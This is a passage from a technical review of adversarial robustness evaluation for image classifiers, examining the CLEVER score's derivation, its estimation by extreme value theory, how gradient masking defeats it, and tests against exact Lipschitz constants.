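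No attack scored 100% across the models. In L-infinity, a targeted version of APGD scored highest, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. BIM with a search over budgets scored 94.6% and 98%, while FGSM scored 62.9% on CIFAR-10. In L1, EAD scored 70% on CIFAR-10 and 90.7% on ImageNet. CW did not make the top five in L2, but AttackBench had to shorten CW's search drastically to fit the limit, so the ranking is weak evidence of how CW performs at its usual settings.

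The choice of software mattered as much as the choice of attack. On CIFAR-10 in L1, the original APGD code scored 90.9% and the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored 26%. The Toolbox version restarted from five random points by default and used up its passes before it could try smaller perturbation budgets. On ImageNet in L-infinity, the original code scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97%. The two used different losses by default, which may explain the gap. AttackBench also found programming errors that made some attacks crash.

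The best-known distance is only an upper bound on the true minimum. If every attack in the pool misses a closer adversarial example, the scores don't change. All the attacks in AttackBench rely on gradients, so gradient masking could defeat many of them at once.

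## How the CLEVER score is computed

Attacks give only upper bounds on the minimum distortion. A lower bound follows from a limit on how fast the margin can fall near the image, and CLEVER estimates that limit instead of proving it. CLEVER stands for "Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness", and each part of the name refers to a step in the calculation.

### A lower bound from the steepest slope

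Let $g$ be the margin of the predicted class $c$ over one rival class $j$, and let $B_p(x_0, R)$ be the ball of all points within Lp distance $R$ of the image $x_0$. The local Lipschitz constant $L$ is the largest gradient norm in that ball, measured in the dual norm:

$$L = \max_{x \in B_p(x_0, R)} \|\nabla g(x)\|_q.$$

The theorem that Weng and colleagues use states that no change smaller than

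$$\min\left(\frac{g(x_0)}{L},\; R\right)$$

can make the network prefer class $j$ to class $c$.

The proof is short. Take any change $\delta$ smaller than $R$. The straight line from $x_0$ to $x_0 + \delta$ stays inside the ball, so at every point on it the gradient norm is at most $L$. By the definition of the dual norm, the margin then falls by at most $L$ per unit of distance along the line, and therefore

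$$g(x_0 + \delta) \;\ge\; g(x_0) - L\,\|\delta\|_p.$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever $\|\delta\|_p$ is less than $g(x_0)/L$. To rule out every wrong label, we take the smallest bound over the other classes, as in the linear case.

The cap $R$ is needed because $L$ covers only slopes inside the ball. The single-input margin $1 - 5t - 20t^2$ shows what goes wrong without the cap. It reaches zero at about $t = 0.131$, and its steepest slope within distance $R$ of the starting point is $5 + 40R$.

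| $R$ | $L$ | $g(x_0)/L$ | Bound with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7 | 0.143 | 0.05 |
| 0.108 | 9.3 | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| 0.2 | 13 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 205 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

In the first row, the ratio alone would give a safe distance of 0.143, but an adversarial example exists just beyond 0.131 because the curve steepens outside the ball, where $L$ doesn't apply. In the last row, the bound is correct but almost useless because the ball includes very steep parts of the curve far from where the margin first reaches zero. The best radius is the one at which the ratio equals $R$.

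Even at the best radius, the bound can be far too cautious. The margin $1 - 5t + 7t^2$ never reaches zero, but the largest distance the theorem can guarantee is 1/7. The guarantee must hold even for a margin that falls at the steepest rate all the way to zero, whereas this one levels off before it gets there.

#### Where the theorem comes from

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, had already proved this bound for classifiers with continuously differentiable outputs. Their version takes the largest value over all $R$. For a linear classifier, the bound equals the exact minimum distortion.

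They also explain why the constant should be local. An ideal robust classifier would be nearly flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. A global Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope anywhere, would reflect only the transitions, even for an image far from any of them. Szegedy and colleagues had bounded the global constant by multiplying a constant for each layer. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than these global bounds, which makes the guaranteed distance up to eight times larger.

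"Cross" in CLEVER refers to the use of the slope of the difference between two logits, called the margin. Bounding each logit's slope separately and adding the two bounds is also valid, but the result can be much looser. Suppose the gradients of the two logits are (10, 10) and (7, 6). Their L2 norms add up to 23.4, but the margin's gradient is (3, 4), with a norm of only 5, because the rise in one logit cancels most of the rise in the other.

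Dividing the margin by its slope $L$ also makes the score independent of the scale of the logits, because multiplying every logit by ten multiplies both the margin and $L$ by ten. This matters for networks trained with defensive distillation, which have unusually large logits.

#### ReLU networks

A ReLU network's gradient jumps at the boundaries between its linear regions. On a boundary the gradient doesn't exist, so Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem doesn't cover these networks. Weng and colleagues extended it by replacing the gradient norm with the steepest one-sided slope in any direction. A straight line crosses only finitely many boundaries, so the argument works on each piece of the line between two crossings, and the pieces add up to the same inequality. (For networks that can be differentiated twice, Weng, Zhang and colleagues, in *On extensions of clever*, derive a second-order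 score.)

Software can still return a wrong slope exactly on a boundary. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, give the example $2x - \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $x$ and so has slope 1 everywhere. PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, computes a slope of 2 at $x = 0$. They prove that backpropagation gives valid slopes for almost every choice of weights. The issue hardly affects CLEVER, because a randomly chosen point has zero probability of landing on a boundary.

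### Estimating the constant from samples

Computing the margin $g(x_0)$ takes one run of the network, but the constant $L$ is harder to compute. Jordan and Dimakis note that computing the exact L2 constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard. For an ImageNet network, the ball has 150,528 dimensions, so searching it exhaustively is infeasible.

A simple way to estimate $L$ is to sample points in the ball, compute the gradient norm at each and keep the largest. This maximum never exceeds $L$, and it is smaller than $L$ unless a sample hits a point where the gradient norm is largest. Underestimating $L$ is worse than overestimating it, because it makes the bound too large. Weng and colleagues also point out that the size of the underestimate is unknown.

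They therefore use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in samples. Draw a batch of $n$ independent values from some distribution and keep only the largest, then do this again for many batches. The Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem states that if the distribution of these maxima, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles down to a limit with some spread as $n$ grows, the limit belongs to one of three families:

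- The Gumbel family has no upper limit.
- The Fréchet family has no upper limit either, and very large values are more common.
- The reverse Weibull family has a finite upper endpoint.

Gradient norms in the ball can't exceed $L$, so Weng and colleagues choose the reverse Weibull family. The probability that a batch maximum is at most $y$ is then

$$G(y) = \exp\left\{-\left(\frac{a - y}{b}\right)^{c}\right\} \quad \text{for } y < a,$$

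and 1 for $y \ge a$. The scale $b$ sets how spread out the maxima are, the shape $c$ (unrelated to the class $c$) sets how they thin out towards the top, and the location $a$ is the endpoint, the value that no maximum can exceed. The fitted endpoint serves as the estimate of $L$. In effect, the method looks at how the maxima crowd together near the top of their range and extrapolates to the value where they would stop.

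The theorem does not fully justify this choice, because a bounded quantity can have maxima of the Gumbel type if values close to its limit are rare enough. In ReLU networks, the gradient is also constant within each linear region, so the gradient norm takes only finitely many values in the ball. For a network with one hidden layer of $U$ units and $d$ inputs, Weng and colleagues bound the number of regions by $\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{U}{i}$, which is 7 for three units and two inputs. If the batches were large enough, every batch would include a point from the steepest region. All the maxima would then be equal, leaving no spread to fit, and the theorem's condition would fail. Real networks have so many regions that batches of practical size are far too small for this to happen, and the sampled norms look continuous. The reverse Weibull distribution is then an approximation that has to be justified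 by how well it fits.

### The targeted algorithm

The inputs are a classifier, an image $x_0$ with predicted class $c$, a target class $j$, a norm $p$, a radius $R$, the number of batches $N_b$ and the number of samples per batch $N_s$. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Set $g = f_c - f_j$ and $q = p/(p-1)$, and start an empty list $S$.
2. Draw a point uniformly at random from the ball $B_p(x_0, R)$.
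3. Compute the gradient of $g$ at that point by backpropagation and record its Lq norm.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $N_s$ norms, then add the largest to $S$ and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until $S$ holds $N_b$ maxima.
6. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to $S$ by maximum likelihood and call its endpoint $\hat a$.
7. Return $\min(g(x_0)/\hat a,\, R)$.

Computing the score doesn't involve searching for an adversarial example or checking the label at the sampled points. Maximum likelihood means choosing the $a$, $b$ and $c$ that make the observed maxima most probable. The distribution gives zero probability to values above $a$, so the fitted endpoint can't be below the largest observed maximum. Using the fitted endpoint instead of that maximum can therefore lower the score but can't raise it.

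#### From batch maxima to a score

Suppose the margin is 2.0 and the radius is 1, and we draw five batches of four points each. The gradient norms are:

| Batch | Gradient norms | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9, 3.6, 3.1, 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 4.2, 3.3, 2.7, 3.8 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 3.0, 3.5, 4.8, 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 3.9, 2.8, 3.4, 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 2.5, 3.7, 3.0, 4.5 | 4.5 |

The list $S$ is 3.6, 4.2, 4.8, 3.9 and 4.5. To simplify the arithmetic, this example fixes the shape $c$ at 2 and fits only the other two parameters. The maximum likelihood estimate of the endpoint is then 5.0, slightly above the largest value in the list. The score is 2.0/5.0 = 0.40, which is below the cap of 1. Using the largest sampled norm instead of the estimated endpoint would have given 2.0/4.8 = 0.42. With a margin of 10, the ratio would have been 2.0 and the algorithm would have returned 1.

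The endpoint depends on the shape parameter $c$. With $c$ fixed at 3, the same five maxima give an endpoint of 5.3 and a score of 0.38. Five maxima are too few to estimate the shape well, which is one reason to collect hundreds.

#### How the published code does the fit

Fitting all three parameters at once is delicate, so Weng and Zhang (2017) take several precautions in *clever.py*. The script flips the sign of the maxima so that a standard Weibull routine can handle them, then shifts and rescales them to a convenient range. The routine can return a poor fit if its starting shape is too far from the correct value, so the script tries seven starting shapes from 0.1 to 100 and keeps the fit with the highest p-value in a goodness-of-fit test. If that p-value is below 0.001, the script uses the largest sampled norm instead of extrapolating.

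The routine also sometimes diverges to huge parameter values, so by default the script adds a small penalty on the square of the shape parameter. A very large shape goes with an endpoint far above the data, so the penalty also limits how far the fit extrapolates, which tends to keep the score higher.

The script reports $g(x_0)/\hat a$ without capping it at $R$, so users have to check that the result is below $R$.

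### The untargeted score

The untargeted score is the smallest targeted score over all classes other than the predicted one. With ten classes, this takes nine runs of the targeted algorithm. ImageNet classifiers usually have 1,000 classes, so computing the score would take 999 runs.

The documentation in huanzhang12's GitHub repository, *CLEVER*, suggests that the score for the runner-up class, the one with the second-highest probability, roughly reflects untargeted robustness because that class is usually among the easiest to reach. This shortcut can overestimate the untargeted score but can't underestimate it, because the untargeted score is the smallest of the scores for all the target classes. Weng and colleagues' averages suggest that the error can be large. For an ordinary convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the average L2 score was 0.123 for the runner-up class and 0.072 untargeted.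 For a network with one hidden layer, it was 0.599 and 0.219. The comparison is rough because the targeted averages cover 500 images and the untargeted ones 100, but the choice of images is unlikely to explain an almost threefold difference.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes both versions, which Nicolae and colleagues describe as the functions `clever_t` and `clever_u`. Both functions apply the cap. According to the toolbox's online documentation, the untargeted function has a default starting shape of 1.0, but the user has to choose the number of batches, the batch size, the radius and the norm. Two scores are comparable only if those four choices match.

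### Settings and cost

Weng and colleagues used 500 batches of 1,024 samples and a radius of 5 in all their experiments. This requires 512,000 gradients for one image and one target, about 57 times as many as the 9,000 that the CW attack requires with Chen and colleagues' settings. But the samples are independent, so a graphics card can process many at once, whereas each step of an attack depends on the previous one.

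On one GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2017, the time per batch was:

| Network | Seconds per batch | 500 batches | 50 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 2.9 | 24 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| ResNet-50 | 5.0 | 42 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| Inception-v3 | 8.9 | 74 minutes | 7.4 minutes |

The 2.9 seconds is the time to compute one batch maximum, which Weng and colleagues call a "sample", not the time to compute a single gradient. At 500 batches, one such card would take about 29 days to score 100 images against three targets on all three networks, and about as long to compute an untargeted score for a single image on ResNet-50. Newer hardware shortens these times but doesn't change the number of gradients.

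A radius of 5 is large when pixel values span a range of width 1. No two valid images are then more than 1 apart in L-infinity, so most of an L-infinity ball of radius 5 consists of points that aren't valid images. Hein and Andriushchenko mention that the maximum can be restricted to valid inputs, which can only lower $L$ and so tighten the bound. Weng and colleagues' published algorithm instead samples the whole ball.

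A large radius also affects where the samples fall. In 150,528 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. If we draw points uniformly from an L2 ball of radius 5, half of them are more than 4.9999 from the image. The average L2 scores for ImageNet networks are below 0.7, so practically all the sampled gradients come from points several times further from the image than the distances the score estimates.

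### Checks on the fitted endpoint

Weng and colleagues used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to check whether the reverse Weibull distribution fits the batch maxima of each image. The test measures the largest gap between the observed and fitted distributions and rejects the fit when that gap is too large to be due to chance. At a 5% significance level, at least 98% of images passed for the three ImageNet networks. The lowest pass rate for any combination of network, norm and target type was 93.3%, for an MNIST network with bounded ReLU units, which have an upper limit on their output.

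These pass rates are weaker evidence than they look. Even if the distribution were exactly right, a fair test at the 5% level would reject about 5% of images. Yet all 500 images passed for several of the small networks, which would almost never happen with a fair test. This is probably because the fit and the test use the same maxima. Fitting a curve to the maxima brings it close to them, and standard p-values don't allow for that. The published code also chooses the best p-value out of seven fits, which makes passing easier still. In addition, the test mostly reflects the middle of the distribution, where the maxima are, and two curves that agree well there can have quite different endpoints.

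Comparing the endpoint with the true constant is a better check, and Jordan and Dimakis did this on networks small enough to calculate the constant exactly. Their method, LipMIP, writes both the forward and backward passes of a ReLU network as a mixed-integer program, much as Tjeng and colleagues did for the forward pass alone. Jordan and Dimakis tested networks with three hidden layers of 20 units that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, and networks with ten inputs trained on artificial data.

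| Method | Error in $L$, 1s and 7s | Error in $L$, artificial data |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient norm | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER's estimate | −37% | +28% |

On the digit networks, the extreme value fit reduced the underestimate of $L$ only slightly. It also took about 60 times as long as the simple maximum, probably because it used more samples, so even that small improvement may come from the extra samples rather than the fit. An $L$ that is 37% too low makes the ratio $g(x_0)/L$ about 59% too high. On the artificial data, the fit overestimated $L$. An $L$ that is 28% too high makes the ratio about 22% too low, which is a safe error because it understates robustness.

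These networks are tiny, and the regions differ from the ones Weng and colleagues used, so the percentages don't carry over to ImageNet networks. But they do show that the estimate can miss by about a third in either direction, even with few inputs. Jordan and Dimakis also found that the estimators they compared became less accurate as a network trained. Methods that give a proved upper bound on $L$ weren't closer to the truth, but they always erred on the safe side, and in the same test they all overestimated $L$ by at least 39%. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists only CLEVER under extreme value theory, and most of the other methods it covers give upper bounds.

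### Scores and attack distances on 11 networks

Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with attack distances on four MNIST networks, four CIFAR-10 networks and three ImageNet networks. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 sets each included a network with one hidden layer, a seven-layer convolutional network, and two defended versions of the convolutional network, one using defensive distillation and the other bounded ReLU. The researchers ran the CW and BIM attacks on correctly classified images until both succeeded every time, so the average distances don't leave out any failed attacks. Each image had three targets: the runner-up class, a random class and the least likely class.

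The average L2 results for 100 ImageNet images were:

| Network | Runner-up: CLEVER | CW | Random: CLEVER | CW | Least likely: CLEVER | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.234 | 0.287 | 0.466 | 0.595 | 0.524 | 0.628 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.134 | 0.212 | 0.299 | 0.647 | 0.357 | 0.767 |
| MobileNet | 0.144 | 0.190 | 0.439 | 0.603 | 0.617 | 0.837 |

The average score is between 46% and 83% of the average CW distance. If the scores were true lower bounds, the average minimum distortion for random targets on Inception-v3 would lie between 0.466 and 0.595, a narrow range for a network of that size. Weng and colleagues take the small gap as a sign that CW is close to the best possible L2 attack. The gap is evidence of this only if CLEVER is a lower bound, because a score that is too high would also produce a small gap.

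The documentation gives an example for ResNet-50 on a single photograph of a bustard, using 100 batches of 512 samples. The L2 scores were 0.132 for the runner-up class (ptarmigan), 0.612 for a random class (pay-phone) and 0.644 for the least likely class (chickadee). The corresponding CW distances were 0.160, 0.820 and 0.853. The score correctly identified the ptarmigan as by far the easiest target, using 51,200 gradients per target instead of 512,000.

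CLEVER does less well at ranking the three networks. For random targets, the CW distances rank ResNet-50 as the most robust, followed by MobileNet and then Inception-v3, while CLEVER gives the reverse order. The average CW distances are within 9% of each other, so with 100 images their order could be due to chance. However, ResNet-50's CLEVER score is about a third below those of the other two networks, and the CW distances show no such gap. For the other two target types, the two measures agree on the most robust network but not on the order of the remaining two.

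In L-infinity, the scores are much further from the attack distances. For random targets, CLEVER averages 0.002 on each ImageNet network, and BIM averages 0.010 to 0.012. Part of this gap probably arises because the smallest of the eight budgets Weng and colleagues tried with BIM was 0.01, so BIM could hardly produce a smaller distance. For runner-up targets on MobileNet, CW reached an average L-infinity distance of 0.006 even though it minimises L2 distance, while BIM's average was 0.010.

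#### Defended networks

Defensive distillation raised both the CLEVER score and the CW attack distance. For random targets on CIFAR-10, the L2 CLEVER score rose from 0.146 to 0.307 and the CW distance from 0.372 to 0.624. On MNIST, both rose by around 10%. Because CLEVER divides the margin by its slope, the larger logits of a distilled network can't alone explain the higher scores.

With bounded ReLU on CIFAR-10, both the CLEVER score and the CW distance fell, and Weng and colleagues conclude that the defence doesn't work there. On MNIST, the score for random targets more than doubled, from 1.227 to 2.565, but the CW distance fell from 2.005 to 1.923, which leaves the average score above the average distance of successful attacks. Weng and colleagues conclude that the defence made this network more resilient, but the attack results don't support that.

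#### The older slope method

Wood and Zhang used extreme value theory to estimate Lipschitz constants in 1996, before CLEVER. For functions of a single input, they proposed drawing pairs of points, calculating the slope between the points in each pair, and fitting a reverse Weibull distribution to the largest slopes. Weng and colleagues tried this method on their small networks, and it failed badly. For random targets on the ordinary convolutional MNIST network, its average L2 "lower bound" was 9.6, although CW had found adversarial examples at an average distance of 2.0. On the CIFAR-10 counterpart, the figures were 2.5 and 0.37.

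Estimating $L$ from slopes fails because the input has many dimensions. In one dimension, the slope between two nearby points is close to the derivative. In many dimensions, the slope measures only the component of the gradient along the line between the points, and a random line is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. With 784 dimensions, the typical slope along a random direction is about 1/28 of the gradient norm. The largest slopes are closer to $L$ but still far below it, so the resulting bound is far too large. CLEVER avoids this problem by using backpropagation to compute the whole gradient at each point.

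#### Fewer batches

Weng and colleagues also recomputed the L2 scores with 50, 100 and 250 batches. On the ImageNet networks, 50 or 100 batches usually gave nearly the same score as 500, with a tenth or a fifth of the computation. The exception among the small networks was again the MNIST network with bounded ReLU, whose score kept changing as the number of batches grew. Weng and colleagues suggest starting with a small number of batches and doubling it until the score stops changing.

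A stable score means that randomness in the sampling no longer matters much, but the endpoint may still be far from $L$. If the function is steepest in a region of the ball so small that 50 batches miss it, 500 batches will very probably miss it too, and the score will look just as stable.

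## Whether the CLEVER score is a lower bound

The theorem behind CLEVER gives a lower bound on the minimum distortion, calculated from the local Lipschitz constant $L$ or a larger number. The CLEVER score uses an estimate of $L$ instead. If the estimate is too low, the score is larger than the bound the theorem proves, and the distance from the image to an adversarial example may be smaller than the score.

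Underestimating the Lipschitz constant $L$ doesn't always push the CLEVER score above the true minimum adversarial distance, because the distance the theorem guarantees is often smaller than the true one. For example, suppose a classifier with a single input has margin $1 - 5t + 5t^2$ when that input is shifted by $t$. The margin reaches zero at about $t = 0.276$, where the label changes. Its steepest slope within distance 0.3 is 8, so the theorem guarantees a distance of 1/8 = 0.125. If $L$ is estimated as 5, the score is 0.2, which is more than the theorem guarantees but still below the true distance. If $L$ is estimated as 3.5, the score is 0.286, which is above the true distance. A successful attack can reveal that the score of 0.286 is too high, but showing that 0.2 exceeds the guarantee requires a comparison with the exact constant.

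Descriptions of CLEVER often don't distinguish the lower bound from the estimate of it. Nicolae and colleagues write that CLEVER "estimates" a lower bound, but then explain the score as a distance within which the label can't change, which is true only of the bound. Weng and colleagues list "strong theoretical guarantees" among the advantages of their metric. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) says the approach has "a soundness problem", meaning that the bounds CLEVER reports can be false.

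### Attacks that succeed closer than the score

If an attack changes the label at a distance smaller than the score, the score is not a lower bound for that image. Weng and colleagues counted how often this happened on 100 ImageNet images, using the L2 distances found by the CW attack:

| Network | Least likely target | Random target | Runner-up target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 4% | 2% | 0% |
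| ResNet-50 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Inception-v3 | 25% | 23% | 15% |

Weng et al. conclude that the score is accurate for most images. They concede that it does worse for Inception-v3, but add that the attack distance is fairly close to the score in these cases. That is a reasonable defence of the score as an estimate, but it doesn't help someone who needs a guarantee, because they would have to run the attack to find out which quarter of the scores are wrong.

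The percentages are also minimums. CW distances are themselves too large on many images, so a score can lie above the true minimum distortion and below the CW distance, and the count treats it as correct. (With 100 images, sampling error alone makes the 25% compatible with anything from about 17% to 35%.)

No L-infinity score exceeded an attack distance on these three networks. But the average scores were so far below the average attack distances that a typical score could have been twice the true minimum adversarial distance and still been smaller than the distance found by any of the attacks.

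On the smaller networks, even some of the averages are the wrong way round. Weng and colleagues report 33 pairs of average L2 scores and CW distances, one for each network and target type, and the score is larger in five of them:

| Network | Target | Average score | Average CW distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Least likely | 3.312 | 2.349 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Random | 2.565 | 1.923 |
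| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Runner-up | 1.583 | 1.404 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 1.383 | 1.128 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 0.599 | 0.262 |

Both averages in a row cover the same images, so at least one image in each row must have a score above its attack distance. Weng and colleagues say only that the score is smaller "in most cases".

The two networks with one hidden layer also have unexpected scores across target types. On CIFAR-10, the average score is about 0.6 for all three types, while the CW distance falls from 1.123 for the least likely class to 0.262 for the runner-up. The runner-up class has the smallest margin, so it should normally have the lowest score too.

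### Goodfellow's staircase

The violations above could be ordinary estimation error. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, argued that the score can also fail completely, and for the same reason that attacks do. His counterexample starts with any ordinary, vulnerable network and puts a rounding step in front of it:

$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c}.$$

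This function rounds each pixel value up to the next multiple of $1/c$, so its graph is a staircase. With $c = 255$ it reduces the input to 8-bit precision, which ordinary image files already have, and the network works as before. But the staircase is flat except at the jumps, and a random point has zero probability of landing on one. Every gradient that CLEVER samples is therefore zero. The estimate of $L$ is then zero, the ratio $g(x_0)/L$ is infinite, and the algorithm returns its cap, the radius $R$.

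In the linear example with margin $1 + 3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2$, suppose both inputs start at multiples of 1/255. The staircase raises the L2 minimum distortion only from 0.200 to about 0.201, but it raises the CLEVER score from 0.2 to 5 at Weng and colleagues' usual radius.

A staircase function has jumps, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant and the theorem doesn't cover it. Goodfellow answers this objection by replacing each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramp takes up a fraction $w$ of each step, its slope is $1/w$, and a random value lands on a flat part with probability $1 - w$. The function now meets the theorem's condition, and as $w$ shrinks, the chance that a fixed number of samples includes a non-zero gradient goes to zero.

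Goodfellow notes that the staircase can go anywhere in the model, and its position determines how small $w$ has to be. If it rounds the inputs of an ImageNet network, any one of 150,528 values landing on a ramp is enough to produce a non-zero gradient. To keep the chance of that below 1% over 512,000 samples, $w$ must be about $10^{-13}$. If it rounds the logits, only the two logits in the margin matter, and $w = 10^{-8}$ is enough. The true Lipschitz constant is then about a hundred million times larger than without the staircase, so the theorem's bound falls almost to zero. The score instead rises to the cap, while the minimum distortion hardly changes.

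Goodfellow also argues that functions computed on a digital computer can't satisfy the theorem's conditions. Computers store numbers with finitely many digits, so the output of any function that isn't constant changes in small jumps. His more practical example is a sigmoid unit, which squashes its input into the range from 0 to 1. When the input is large, the output rounds to exactly 1 and the computed gradient to exactly 0, as on the flat part of a step function.

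Finally, he argues that these failures occur without warning. CLEVER has no check for whether a good score comes from a robust network or from vanished gradients. This seems too pessimistic for the full staircase, because a score equal to the cap on every image ought to make anyone suspicious. Partial masking is harder to notice, because if it hides only the steepest gradients, the score rises by a believable amount.

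### The reply with BPDA

Weng and colleagues replied in October 2018 that these concerns "can be safely eliminated". They address three kinds of masking. They say CLEVER avoids numerical saturation in the softmax because it uses logits. They add that if gradients are distorted only very close to an image, most of the many random points CLEVER samples should fall outside the distorted area. For layers with no useful derivative, such as the staircase, they use BPDA and record the ordinary network's gradient at each transformed sample.

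They tested this on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet network with 121 layers, with two transformations that mask gradients. One cut each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression at quality 75. The average L2 scores for 100 images, with 200 batches of 1,024 samples each, were:

| Transformation | Runner-up target | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
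| Bit-depth reduction | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |

The experiment tested whether masking would inflate the scores, but they fell by 19% to 28%. This could mean that the transformations lower the margins, that the gradients are steeper at the transformed images, or both. Weng and colleagues give a single average CW distance for each target type (0.528 for random targets), so it is unclear whether the scores for the transformed networks are below the distances at which an attack on those networks succeeds.

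The reply answers Goodfellow's point about finite precision well. Backpropagation applies the derivative rule for each operation, so it approximates the slope of the idealised function, not of the tiny jumps that rounding causes. Finite precision alone is therefore not a serious problem for CLEVER. The reply's answer on saturation is weaker, because using logits removes the softmax at the end of the network, but Goodfellow's example was about sigmoid units inside it.

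The reply works for the staircase only if the evaluator knows the layer is there and has a smooth substitute for it. Weng and colleagues accept this, and describe CLEVER as a white-box tool for designers who know how their network processes its input. This condition is fair for a designer checking a known rounding layer. However, the reply doesn't cover masking that arose unintentionally during training, since there may be no single layer to replace. The condition also makes a high score for someone else's network hard to trust without reading the code carefully.

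BPDA doesn't make the score a lower bound again, even with full knowledge of the layer. The theorem limits how far the margin can fall when the *network's* input moves a given distance, but a rounding layer can turn a tiny change in the image into a large change in what the network receives. Suppose a defence keeps only two bits, rounding values down to multiples of 1/4, and both inputs of the linear example start at exactly 0.5. BPDA gives the exact gradient, (3, 4), everywhere, so the score is 0.2. But lowering both inputs even slightly drops each rounded value to 0.25, and the margin falls to 1 − 0.75 − 1 = −0.75. The minimum distortion is practically zero, so the score is not a lower bound.

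### What the extreme value limit can justify

For a network with no masking layer, the case for the score rests on extrapolating from the batch maxima to $L$. For a ReLU network, the extreme value theorem can't strictly justify this step. The gradient norm takes only finitely many values, as Weng and colleagues prove for networks with one hidden layer, so with large enough batches every maximum would equal $L$. (Their theorem calls the distribution function piecewise linear, but the proof shows that it is piecewise constant.)

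In practice the batches are far too small for that, and they can miss the steepest region. Suppose the gradient norms spread smoothly up to 5 almost everywhere in the ball, but the norm is 50 in one region that fills a billionth of the volume. With 512,000 samples, the chance of hitting that region is about 0.05%. In nearly every run, the maxima look like draws from a reverse Weibull distribution with an endpoint near 5, and the ratio comes out ten times larger than the true bound. If the batches were large enough to hit the region routinely, the largest sampled norm would already equal $L$, and extrapolation would be unnecessary.

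In high dimensions, a region can matter even if it holds only a billionth of the volume. Practically all the samples from a radius-5 ball land close to its surface, while the adversarial examples that the CW attack finds for ImageNet networks are mostly less than 1 away from the image in L2. CLEVER will therefore never sample a gradient from the region where the label changes. If the network is steeper there than it is further out, the sampled maxima will not reflect it. This also weakens the claim that random sampling escapes local masking, because the samples avoid the distorted area near the image only by avoiding everything near it.

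Smooth networks, such as those with tanh units, don't have the problem of finitely many values, but the fit has to extrapolate a long way. Near a smooth peak, the gradient norm drops below its maximum $L$ by an amount proportional to the square of the distance from the peak, so the volume in which the norm is within $u$ of $L$ grows like $u^{d/2}$ for $d$ inputs. The exponent $d/2$, which is 392 for an MNIST image, is the shape parameter of the limiting reverse Weibull distribution. If this power law held across the whole ball, the largest of 512,000 sampled norms would typically lie only about 3% of the way from the smallest norm in the ball to $L$, and the fit would have to extrapolate the other 97% from the shape of the curve.

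A goodness-of-fit test can't settle whether the extrapolation is right. With 500 maxima, a fitted curve could be wrong about the 6% closest to the endpoint and still pass at the 5% level. The test also provides no information about regions that no sample hit.

Weng and colleagues' results confirm that the CLEVER score can fail to be a lower bound even when the fit is good. For Inception-v3, every image passed the goodness-of-fit test for every target type, but between 15% and 25% of the L2 scores exceeded the CW distance. Every image also passed for the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, but its average score for runner-up targets was 2.3 times the average CW distance.

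### Comparisons with exact Lipschitz constants

On small networks there is a more direct check, because Jordan and Dimakis can compute $L$ exactly. They tested their digit networks and the networks trained on artificial data with changes measured in L1 as well as L-infinity, and they added untrained networks with random weights. The last column below converts each error in $L$ into the error in the ratio $g(x_0)/L$, before the cap:

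| Networks | Change measured in | Error in $L$, plain sampling | Error in $L$, CLEVER | Error in the ratio, CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1s and 7s, radius 0.1 | L-infinity | −42% | −37% | +59% |
| 1s and 7s, radius 0.1 | L1 | −44% | −38% | +62% |
| 1s and 7s, radius 0.2 | L1 | −35% | −27% | +37% |
| Random weights, 16 inputs | L1 | −30% | −13% | +15% |
| Artificial data, 10 inputs | L1 | −29% | +4% | −4% |
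| Artificial data, 10 inputs | L-infinity | −33% | +28% | −22% |

(The paper's results for artificial data in L1 give the exact method an error of 4% and CLEVER an error of zero. The exact method is the reference and can't have an error, and the running times look swapped too, so the table above assigns the 4% to CLEVER.)

CLEVER came closer than plain sampling in every row, but it used 512,000 points and plain sampling used 1,000, so the extra samples may explain the improvement.

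In four of the six rows, the ratio is larger than the bound the theorem proves. These include all the rows for networks with 784 inputs, the closest of the six to real image classifiers. The scores may still be below the minimum distortion, but only because the theorem leaves slack. A user can't fix the problem with a safety factor, because dividing by 1.6 would roughly correct the first two rows but make the last one much too cautious, and nobody knows the right factor for an ImageNet network.

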